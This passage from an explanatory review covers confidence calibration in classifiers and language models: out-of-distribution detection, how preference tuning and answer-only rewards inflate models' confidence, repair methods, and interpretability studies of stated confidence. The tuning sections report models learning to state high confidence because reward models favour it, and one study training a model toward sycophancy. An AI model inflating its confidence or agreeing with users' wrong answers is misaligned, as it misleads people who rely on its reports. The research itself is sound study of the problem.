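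The theorem is even harder to apply to language models. Their input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which can't be scaled up by a factor such as 20. Their attention layers also multiply parts of the input by one another, so the models are not piecewise linear. Most also contain normalising layers, which rescale the internal values for each input. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2024) that layer normalisation, the type associated with language models, keeps the raw values within limits, so confidence can't approach 100% in the way the theorem describes. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, doesn't prevent this because it limits the values only for the training data.

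A limit on the raw values still doesn't guarantee modest confidence. A lead of 9 is enough for 99.99%, and the limit may be well above that. Testing is therefore needed to find out whether a language model is overconfident about unfamiliar questions, as Xie and colleagues did.

### Realistic unfamiliar images

On more realistic inputs, confidence often falls. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight datasets of images and text and found that, as inputs became less like the training data, the outputs moved towards a constant. This constant was close to the best answer a network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that answer is the frequency of each label in the training data, for example 10% each for ten equally common labels.

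Kang and colleagues also propose a mechanism in which a trained network's weights respond strongly to patterns found in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the layers, and the network's built-in constants increasingly determine the output. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns inputs that are multiplied to make the signal grow. The researchers found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network, and say they cannot yet specify when networks will behave this way.

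Confidence may fall on unfamiliar inputs and still be much too high. In tests by Hein and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's confidence averaged 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images and 80.0% on photographs of house numbers. CIFAR-10 has no category for numbers, so every answer about the house numbers was wrong. The scores moved in the direction that Kang and colleagues describe, but a user who saw 80% beside one of these wrong answers would probably have accepted it.

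Kang and colleagues also used this pattern by training networks to predict the reward for each possible action, with 1 point for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If there are ten equally common labels, choosing one without using the input earns −3.5 on average, so abstaining is best. As inputs become less familiar, the predicted rewards drift towards these constant values, so the network abstains more often without a separate detector.

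### Making confidence fall with distance

Some networks do become uncertain far from their training data. In a radial-basis network, each unit responds to the distance between the input and one training example, and its response fades quickly as the distance grows. Far from every example, all the responses are near zero, so the labels have nearly equal probability. Suppose the score for "launcher" exceeds the score for "truck" by 10e^−*r*², where *r* is the distance from the nearest example. Confidence is then 97.5% at a distance of 1, 54.6% at 2 and 50.0% at 3. Hein and colleagues prove a general version of this and say that finding modern networks with the same property is an important open problem. A radial-basis network depends heavily on how it measures distance, and two images can have similar pixels but show very different things.

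The researchers' remedy was to train ordinary networks differently. In the basic version, half of each batch of training images is noise, and the network learns to give every label the same probability on those images. In the stronger version, the training procedure also searches around each noise image for the variation that produces the highest confidence, and trains the network on that variation. The next table shows the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks on several kinds of image.

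| Images | Ordinary training | With noise | With worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Other everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The training lowered confidence on noise and house numbers and hardly changed the networks' error rates on familiar images. But neither version of the training had any effect on confidence for photographs of everyday objects outside the ten categories. Such inputs are more dangerous for an operator, who can see that random noise is not a vehicle but can easily mistake an unfamiliar vehicle for a familiar one. The theorem still applied, and inputs scaled up far enough produced 99.9% confidence even after the stronger training.

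Rashid and colleagues get around the theorem by adding a label for unfamiliar inputs, whose raw value depends on the squares of the network's internal features. A square eventually outgrows any straight line. In the launcher example, the raw values could be 0.5*a* − 1 for "launcher", 0 for "truck" and 0.05*a*² − 3 for "unfamiliar". At *a* = 10, "launcher" still gets 87%. At *a* = 20, the raw value is 17 for "unfamiliar" and 9 for "launcher", so "unfamiliar" gets 99.97%.

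One study compared ordinary networks with a new method by measuring how many unfamiliar images each accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. On inputs very far from the training data, ordinary networks accepted at least 99% and the new method accepted none. On six more realistic kinds of unfamiliar image, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network accepted 51% on average and the new method 6%. For networks trained on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, the figures were 77% and 26%.

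The squares contributed little to the success on realistic images. A standard "none of the above" label did about as well, accepting 5.7% and 27.5%, because it was also trained on 300,000 random images representing unfamiliar inputs. Another method, which models the distribution of familiar images' internal features, was perfect on far-away inputs but accepted 38% of the realistic ones with CIFAR-10. A proof that confidence falls far from the training data is therefore weak evidence about inputs that resemble that data.

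### Separate detectors and when they can work

An aid can also include a separate detector that checks only whether an input is familiar. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes many designs. Some measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the known categories. Others learn to compress and rebuild familiar images, then flag any image they rebuild badly, although moving a familiar image by one pixel can be enough to cause a large error. Others estimate how probable an input is, but some of these models assign higher probabilities to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones.

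Calibration and detection do not always improve together. Xie and colleagues' method cut the expected calibration error of an image network on CIFAR-10 from 3.4% to 0.5%. But when they set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images, taken from CIFAR-100, that were also accepted fell only from 61% to 60%. Adding a detector can even harm calibration. Rashid and colleagues found that networks with an ordinary "none of the above" label were among the worst calibrated on distorted versions of familiar images, probably because a blurred picture of a known object looks unfamiliar and the extra label takes probability away from the right answer.

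Detectors of unfamiliar images can also raise many false alarms. If a detector flags 94% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones, and 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, it flags 94 unfamiliar images and 495 familiar ones, so about five in six of its warnings are false.

Better engineering could reduce these errors, but no detector can work against every possible kind of unfamiliar input. Fang, Li and colleagues studied when a detector trained only on familiar examples can get arbitrarily close to the best possible performance, given enough examples (*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, 2022; extended in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, 2024). If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, no method achieves this for every case, because the same input could belong to either group. Fang and colleagues prove that it can be impossible even when the two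 groups never overlap.

Suppose a developer has a finite number of training images, and a new image differs slightly from all of them. It could show a familiar type of launcher from a side that wasn't photographed, or it could show a new type. The training images could be identical in both cases, so any rule that gives the right verdict in one case gives the wrong verdict in the other.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen this result. They find that a lack of overlap is not enough for detection even if the number of examples needed can vary from problem to problem without limit. But detection becomes possible if every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance from all familiar ones. A detector that accepts only inputs within that distance of a training example will never accept an unfamiliar input,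 and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill in the familiar region. They suggest that practical detectors may do well on standard tests because the test data have helpful properties of this kind.

Fang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for images whose subject and style clearly differ from those in training. They advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere and recommend different designs for different settings. A developer who reports that a detector catches 94% of unfamiliar inputs should therefore say what those inputs were, because a result on images of house numbers does little to predict whether the detector would notice a new type of launcher.

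### Whether a detector's warning is still the aid's confidence

If the detector simply reads the network's top probability, it adds nothing to the confidence score except a cut-off. A separate detector adds new information, and the developer can either merge it with the score or show it beside the score. To merge them, let *s* be the chance that the output is right if the input is familiar, *u* the chance that the input is unfamiliar, and *r* the aid's accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. The combined score is

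(1 − *u*) × *s* + *u* × *r*.

With *s* = 98%, *u* = 30% and *r* = 25%, the combined score is 76%. This is still a confidence score, and it makes no difference to the user how many programs produced it. But nobody can measure *u* or *r* without knowing what kinds of unfamiliar input will arrive and how often, so the developer can calibrate the combined score only for the unfamiliar inputs she has thought of.

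Merging also hides the reason for the doubt, and the operator needs that reason to decide what to do next. If the aid instead shows "98%, but unlike the training images", she knows the 98% may not apply and that she should look for evidence from another source. That display is more useful, but it includes part of an explanation.

When a change is recorded in the data, as a new radar angle would be, ordinary software can give a more precise warning, such as "viewing angle outside tested range", regardless of the network's confidence. The learned detectors are for changes that don't show up in such records, and the theorems rule out a general guarantee for those.

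## What preference tuning does to a language model's confidence

Further training can make a language model's calibration much worse even when the cases it judges stay the same, and nearly every chat model goes through several rounds of it before release. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but that the match was much weaker after training on human feedback. Researchers have since repeated the comparison on open models, proposed explanations and tried to fix the problem.

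### Why pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities

A language model starts as a base model, which developers train only to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The penalty for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the lowest expected penalty by giving every token its real chance of coming next.

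Suppose a base model gives its preferred answer 70% on a group of questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. If all other answers count as one alternative, the average penalty (log loss) is 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce it to 0.673. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining finds corrections this easy, so a base model should have little miscalibration of this kind left.

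Whole answers are more complicated than single tokens because "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sample many answers to a question, use another language model to group them by meaning, and take the largest group's share as the confidence. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of a certain simple kind would lower its penalty. One such adjustment makes all the "Paris" answers less likely whenever their share is 70%. They also conjecture, with partial proofs, that pretraining makes whichever of these adjustments are easy to learn, and that they are easy only if the model can predict, before writing its first word, how likely it is to give a "Paris" answer.

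If this is right, base models should be calibrated when they answer in a word or a sentence. They may not be calibrated when they reason step by step, because the answer then depends on reasoning they have not yet written. As predicted, in tests on four sets of questions with models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, only base models giving short answers or full sentences were reliably well calibrated.

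### What changes when training rewards the answer

Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model in stages. In supervised instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, with the same penalty as in pretraining. Preference tuning comes next. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two answers, and a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on people's choices, without a reward model.

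Rewarding a model only for its answers does not keep its probabilities accurate. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right, B has a 40% chance, and a right answer scores 1 point. A model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time averages 0.52 points, while one that always answers A averages 0.6. The reward therefore pushes the model's probability of answering A towards 100%. That is a sensible way to choose an answer, but the probability no longer reflects the 40% chance that A is wrong.

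Developers often limit this effect by adding a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. With a penalty of weight β, the optimum multiplies the model's original odds by e^(reward gap / β). In the example, where the reward gap is 0.2, setting β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 7.4 and raises the 60% to 92%.

Reward models can also favour confident wording directly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers from a standard collection, each with a better and a worse answer, and attached random confidence scores on a scale of 0 to 10. They then compared two copies of the same answer, one with a score of 7 to 10 and the other with a score of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when the answer was the worse one of its pair. A language model can therefore get a higher reward by writing "9" instead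 of "3" without improving its answer.

The models' behaviour fits this explanation. On common-sense questions, preference-tuned models mostly stated the highest scores, while their earlier versions used a wider range. Leng and colleagues also write that ordinary preference tuning made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. For one of their two models, Llama3-8B, the calibration error (ECE) of the stated confidence fell in nine of 12 comparisons.

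Better accuracy explains at least part of that fall. When Llama3-8B solved school mathematics problems step by step, preference tuning raised its accuracy from 55% to 74% and lowered its ECE from 44% to 26%, which is almost exactly the tuned model's error rate. A model that states nearly 100% confidence every time has an ECE about equal to its error rate, so its ECE falls as it gets more answers right, even though its scores remain useless for spotting wrong answers.

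Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, propose a different mechanism, which affects the internal probabilities. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, a tuned model tends to give the preferred answer much more than 70% of the two answers' combined probability. The researchers call this preference collapse and argue that it extends to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not that option is right.

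Their four tuned models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, had expected calibration errors between 14% and 20%. These figures are not typical, because the researchers deliberately chose badly calibrated models. Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B was reasonably well calibrated in their tests. Their evidence for the mechanism is also less direct than that of Leng and colleagues, who changed only the confidence score and measured how the reward changed.

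### Six models before and after tuning

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It compares the released base and finished versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It uses the probability a model assigns to each answer's letter as the model's confidence in that answer.

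Chat models normally receive text in a format that labels each message as coming from the user or the assistant. Earlier studies had tested tuned models only in this format, so the format itself could have caused the poor calibration. The researchers therefore tested the tuned models both with and without it.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain text | ECE, tuned, chat format | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned, chat format |
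|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6% | 11.8% | 16.7% | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7% | 8.0% | 10.9% | 74.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3% | 24.0% | 24.2% | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0% | 11.3% | 13.7% | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2% | 38.4% | 42.1% | 49.5% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3% | 22.3% | 24.5% | 73.0% | 74.5% |

Tuning and the chat format together raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 15.8 percentage points on average, of which the chat format accounted for only 2.7. The same changes raised accuracy by 4.8 points, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the increase in calibration error. ECE rose less in the larger model of each family than in the smaller one, and the increase for Llama 3.1 70B was modest.

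The researchers also asked the models how confident they were, in three ways. They measured the probability the model gave to "true" when it judged whether an answer was right, asked for a percentage, and asked for a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". On all three measures, all six models were worse calibrated after tuning. In the chat format, Llama 3.1 70B's ECE for percentages rose from 17% to 41%.

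### The same answer from the model and from a user

In a second experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for the model's confidence in the same answer placed either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. Average confidence was 16 points higher for the assistant's answers with the true-or-false method, 18 points higher with percentages and 27 points higher with phrases. For some wrong answers, confidence rose from close to 0% when the answer appeared as the user's to as much as 60% when it appeared as the model's own.

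Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users, would predict the reverse. The researchers suggest that a model treats an answer as more likely to be correct because it appears in the model's own message. The effect varied widely between models. With percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 for Qwen3 30B. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed it too, with gaps of 8 to 22 points depending on the method.

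In the multiple-choice test, the researchers attributed each of the four options in turn to the model, including ones it would never have chosen. Since only one option can be right, the four confidence scores should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answers were attributed to the model, and to between 135% and 243% when they were attributed to the user. The models were therefore far too confident even when the answers were presented as the user's.

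### Which kind of training is responsible

The six-model comparison cannot isolate the effect of preference tuning, because each finished model had also been through supervised tuning and possibly other training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the stages separately and found that a model was still fairly well calibrated after supervised tuning and became badly miscalibrated only after DPO. One would expect this from their theory, because supervised tuning still uses a proper scoring rule, which DPO does not use.

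Developers also use reinforcement learning on checkable answers to improve a model's reasoning. A program, rather than a human rater, checks whether the solution to a mathematics problem is right or whether code passes its tests. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing, as most tests of language models do.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. Its average confidence on AIME problems rose from 88% to over 98%, and its scores became more alike. The researchers offer a proof that such a reward leads a model to put all its probability on a single solution. But if a problem has several correct solutions, the model could get the same reward by spreading the probability among them. The proof therefore shows only that the reward allows this collapse.

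The next table gives the averages over five sets of mathematics problems. (Accuracy differs slightly between the two kinds of score because asking for a stated confidence changes the prompt.)

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal probability, before | 49.0% | 31.1% | 0.80 |
| Internal probability, after | 60.4% | 24.8% | 0.75 |
| Stated confidence, before | 46.4% | 43.5% | 0.61 |
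| Stated confidence, after | 57.4% | 37.2% | 0.53 |

The ECE fell because the model got more answers right, but both scores became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. After training, the stated confidence separated them little better than chance. Ma and colleagues also report that a measure of overconfidence alone rose from 31% to 36% for the internal probabilities. This measure exceeds the ECE, which should be impossible under their own definition, so the fall in AUROC is more dependable evidence of harm.

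Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, found the same pattern in two other models trained on mathematics. As accuracy rose during training, the models became steadily worse at giving right solutions higher confidence than wrong solutions to the same problem. This is more serious than inflated confidence scores, which temperature scaling could correct.

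Rewarding a model for bad behaviour does not always have a measurable effect on its calibration. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers, with a bonus for confident language. Despite the paper's title, expected calibration error (ECE) on 1,000 MMLU questions rose only from 9.7% to 10.3%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38).

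The experiment was too weak to rule out a larger effect, because training was short and the model tended to correct the planted answers instead of agreeing with them. Sahoo calls the starting model pretrained but attributes this resistance to instruction tuning, so earlier tuning may already have affected the model's calibration. Any damage the training did was easy to repair, since correcting the scores with 200 labelled questions reduced the ECE to 4.2% for the sycophantic model and 6.0% for the original one.

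Tuning may also damage a model's stated confidence less than its internal probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on three sets of questions. The models' stated confidence was typically better calibrated than their internal probabilities, often with about half the ECE. This is compatible with the 2026 results. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared tuned models with base models, whereas Tian and colleagues compared two scores from tuned models, and stated confidence can be the better score even if tuning has damaged both.

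### Repairing the scores after tuning

Temperature scaling is the fix that takes the least computation. Xiao and colleagues compared it with brief further training on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. On new questions from the same collections, the further training cut the four models' ECE from 14–20% to 2–7%, and temperature scaling to 6–11%. The further training also raised accuracy slightly, and the automatic judges preferred the models' answers about as often as before. They then tested both methods on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that neither method had used.

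| Model | ECE, tuned | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu version) | 12.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 8.5% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 13.3% | 11.6% | 2.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 13.2% | 9.9% | 4.2% |

Both repairs carried over to some extent, but for two of the four models the further training was no better than temperature scaling. Xiao and colleagues also trained a model on calibration error alone. Its ECE fell almost to zero, but the model was almost useless because it answered at random and was right 25% of the time. Like Aid A, it was calibrated, but its confidence scores couldn't alert users to likely errors.

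Leng and colleagues tried two ways to correct the reward itself. The first retrains the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on better answers and low stated confidence on worse ones. The second scores each answer without its stated confidence and compares that score with a running average. If the model stated high confidence, this method raises the reward for an above-average answer and lowers it for a below-average one. Neither method requires anyone to label answers as right or wrong.

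On common-sense questions, the second version reduced Llama3-8B's ECE to 4.6%, compared with 17.3% after ordinary preference tuning. But the AUROC stayed at 0.58, so the confidence scores matched the model's accuracy more closely without becoming much more useful for identifying wrong answers. ECE improved fairly broadly across six question sets that were not used in training, although it remained very large on some tasks.

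### Rewarding honest confidence during training

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward for checkable answers so that it also depends on the confidence *q* that the model states. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*y* − (*q* − *y*)².

The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)². This reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, where it is *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

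Some proper scoring rules would fail here. With the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even with honest confidence. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%, which would score zero. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty can never exceed 1.

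The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two paragraphs. In two-thirds of the cases, they removed one or both of those paragraphs. They then tested the model on six other question sets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

| | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, six other collections | AUROC, six other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53% | 0.54 | 40% | 0.54 |
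| Reward for right answers only | 37% | 0.50 | 46% | 0.50 |
| Reward including the Brier score | 3% | 0.69 | 21% | 0.68 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was almost the same with either reward (63.0% and 62.1%). The new reward improved both discrimination and calibration, but on the other collections the model kept almost all of the gain in discrimination and only part of the gain in calibration. Its ECE there was 21%, half that of the base model but seven times the figure on HotpotQA, so a user with a new kind of question could trust the order of the scores more than their values.

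Other experiments have found that accuracy falls. When Ma and colleagues applied Damani and colleagues' method to Qwen3-8B, the model solved 32.8% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 40.0% with the ordinary reward. On one set of programming problems, it scored 26.7%, compared with 32.0%. They explain the drop by arguing that, in an overconfident model, a training step that raises accuracy also tends to raise confidence, and so works against a step that reduces overconfidence. This does not contradict the argument about *p*², which concerns the best possible outcome of training, not the steps taken to reach it.

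One training method rewards the solution and the stated confidence separately. It rewards the solution's tokens for being correct, and the confidence tokens for being close to a target that combines the result of that attempt with the model's success rate over eight attempts at the same problem. Averaged over the mathematics sets, accuracy was 60.8% and the expected calibration error (ECE) of the stated confidence was 12.8%, compared with 57.4% and 37.2% for ordinary training. A version trained on programming also did well on programming problems, but neither result shows whether the benefit would carry over to another subject.

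Wang and colleagues focus on ranking right answers above wrong ones. Their calibration-aware method compares a model's right and wrong solutions to the same problem, and makes the largest corrections where a wrong solution had the higher confidence. On the 2025 AIME problems, the chance that a right solution outranked a wrong one was 79% for their 7-billion-parameter model, against 54% with ordinary training, at similar accuracy. When models could abstain on low-confidence answers, those trained with the method got a larger share of the remaining answers right at the same coverage. The method isn't designed to turn confidence into a probability, so a developer who wanted to apply Chow's rule would still have to calibrate the scores. Wang and colleagues tested it only on mathematics.

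Users who can't retrain a model can still make use of the difference between its confidence in its own answers and in a user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest copying the model's answer into a user's message before asking how confident the model is in it. On MMLU, this lowered the expected calibration error by an average of 10 to 26 points, depending on the method of asking. The average reductions were 6 to 18 points on school mathematics, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options.

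Moving the answer to the user's message takes almost no extra work and makes the model less overconfident, but for some models most of the problem remains. With the true-or-false method, Gemma 3 4B's ECE fell from 65% to about 40%, while the base model's was 2%. There was also no clear general difference between the confidence scores of right and wrong answers, with or without the change, so an operator may still be unable to tell from the scores which answers to check.

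### What developers publish

Because tuning affects models so differently, a buyer would need figures for the particular model on offer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no published calibration figures for nine models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. They name the GPT-4 report as an earlier exception and present their review as an illustration that may have missed isolated cases. The review does not cover the Gemini 4 and Claude Fable models that now lead the AA-Omniscience ranking, so it does not show whether developers have begun to publish such figures with their newest models.

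Outsiders can measure a finished model's stated confidence on questions with known answers, but they cannot compare its confidence before and after preference tuning unless the developer also releases the base model. An organisation that relies on the scores has to test them on its own kind of cases, and again after every update, because a new round of tuning can make a model more accurate while making its confidence scores less reliable.

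## Whether a model's stated confidence reflects what it knows

When a language model writes "I am 80% sure", it generates those words in the same way as the rest of its text. Training can inflate the figure, but users also need to know what the figure is based on. It could reflect how easily the answer came, as measured by the probabilities the model gave to the answer's tokens. It could come from a separate assessment of the finished answer, much as a person can blurt out a reply and then realise it is wrong. Or it could imitate how people write about confidence, with little connection to the answer.

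If stated scores only reflect how fluently the model produced its answer, they can't reveal an error it produced fluently, and they add no information beyond the token probabilities. If they come from a separate assessment of the answer, they might catch such an error. If the model is only imitating statements of confidence, the scores are useless as a warning. More than one of these accounts could apply at once, since a model could assess its answer and still choose the number largely by habit.

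### Where the number comes from

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (March 2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for the point at which a model computes its stated confidence. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models. They showed it a trivia question and its earlier answer, then asked it to choose a confidence category. A language model processes text from left to right, so its internal values at one token (its activations) can't depend on later tokens. Anything the model has stored at the line break just after the answer must therefore have been computed before the request for a score.

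The researchers found that the line break did hold a confidence signal, and that the stated score depended on it:

- Adding a pattern typical of high-confidence answers to the activations at the line break raised the stated score, and adding the opposite pattern lowered it. The same changes one token later had no effect.
- Copying the activations at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the score, although the question and answer on the page stayed the same. Copying in the other direction raised it. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence caused no such shift.
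- Preventing the model from looking back at the question and answer when it wrote the score made almost no difference. In a version with a shorter prompt, preventing it from looking back at the line break changed about 21% of the scores, compared with about 10% for a control.

The model thus seems to assess its answer automatically and look up that assessment when someone asks for it. Six measures of fluency, based on the answer's token probabilities, together accounted for only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break accounted for 38%. Changing the activations where the answer begins, which determine its first word, did not affect the score.

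Gemma's stated confidence was slightly worse at picking out errors than its average token probability (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75), although it contained information that the token probabilities lacked. The interventions changed only some of the scores, and Kumaran and colleagues accept that other mechanisms may contribute. They found much the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a model that reasons before answering.

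### The case for imitation

The evidence that models merely imitate confident language is weaker. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) traces the idea to experiments in which adding phrases such as "I'm sure" to a prompt greatly changed a model's accuracy, and phrases expressing high certainty lowered it. The survey suggests that models copy the language of confidence from their training data without tracking real uncertainty.

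*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) traces models' stated confidence to their training data. For each test question, the researchers retrieved ten training documents that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a confidence score. They estimated each document's influence on the score by comparing how training on the document and training on the test text would change the model's parameters. They summarized the results as a ratio, which is above 1 when the first group of documents usually had more influence than the second. The ratio was 1.42 for OLMo2-7B but 0.78 for the larger OLMo2-13B, which the researchers take as a sign that the larger model may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

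This measure is indirect, because the researchers did not retrain a model without the documents to see whether its scores changed. The ratios also stayed nearly the same when the researchers left the stated score out of the calculation. This suggests that the ratio depends mostly on the wording of the question and the request, and very little on the stated score, though the researchers present it as a sign of robustness.

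Pure imitation is also hard to reconcile with the swaps in Gemma, where the score followed an internal state tied to a particular answer. More plausibly, models do assess their answers but lose much of that assessment when they turn it into a number by habit.

### Whether models act on their confidence

If a model has an internal sense of confidence, it might use that to decide when to abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, March 2026), a second DeepMind study, tested this on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B with 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Each model first had to answer every question, so the researchers could measure its confidence before abstaining was possible. It was then given the same questions with an extra option to decline.

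GPT-4o's earlier confidence, based on its recalibrated answer probabilities, was by far the best predictor of when it would decline to answer, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or subject matter. To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers altered Gemma's activations while it answered. Strengthening a high-confidence pattern cut its abstention rate to 7%, and strengthening the opposite pattern raised it to 66.5%. Some effect on abstention was to be expected, because they had derived the pattern from the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option to decline. Still, most of the effect came from changes in confidence, and about a quarter came from a change in the confidence threshold for answering.

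The stated score also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for the answer probabilities. However, it was worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two measures were only loosely correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. In Gemma, the activations just before the answer predicted each measure better than the other measure did. The researchers conclude that both measures only partly reflect a richer internal state.

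Even that richer state contained little information about whether the answer was right. A predictor trained on those activations had an AUROC of only 0.59, about the same as the answer probabilities. GPT-4o therefore gained little by abstaining. It declined 57% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. It also did not follow stated thresholds literally. When told to answer if it was more than 46% sure, it would still decline about half the time at 80% confidence. A developer who writes a threshold from Chow's rule into the prompt therefore has to test how the model applies it.

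### What the number leaves out

A model's activations sometimes contain usable signs of error that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B 1,000 trivia questions. It answered 57% correctly but gave nearly all its answers the highest confidence, and the scores had an AUROC of 0.55. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations reached 0.84.

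Cacioli tried to close the gap by training the model to state a confidence that matched how often it had answered each practice question correctly in ten attempts. The planned experiment failed because it left out questions that the model usually got wrong. Nearly all the remaining examples had high confidence, so the model had few examples of when to be unsure, and AUROC fell to 0.51. A later, exploratory version included those questions and reached an AUROC of 0.77 on new questions, but the model then almost always stated either 5% or 95%. Answers given 5% were right 22% of the time, and those given 95% were right 77% of the time. Overall accuracy also fell by 7.5 percentage points.

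The way a model reports its confidence also affects how well the report reflects what it knows. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles, such as one in which a pencil is in a red, white or blue box and is known not to be in the white one. This information doesn't settle whether the pencil is in the blue box. On such puzzles, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in ordinary words, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5.

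The researchers then found 20 internal features that were active when the model expressed uncertainty and tripled their strength. This corrected nearly all of the 34 mistakes in ordinary words and 30 of the 82 mistakes with "I don't know", but only one of the 241 mistakes with a numerical score. The features that led the model to write "might" had almost no effect on how often it wrote "5". The prompt for the numerical score was somewhat ambiguous, and the study covered one small model without step-by-step reasoning, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other models.

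Stated scores are sometimes better than this. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models from different families 100 trivia questions and, after correcting mistakes in the answer key, found AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94. These figures are imprecise because one model made only nine errors and the other eight. Rewording the request for a score without changing its meaning also moved the scores of 4–9% of the answers across an 80% cut-off.

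### Coding agents' forecasts of their own success

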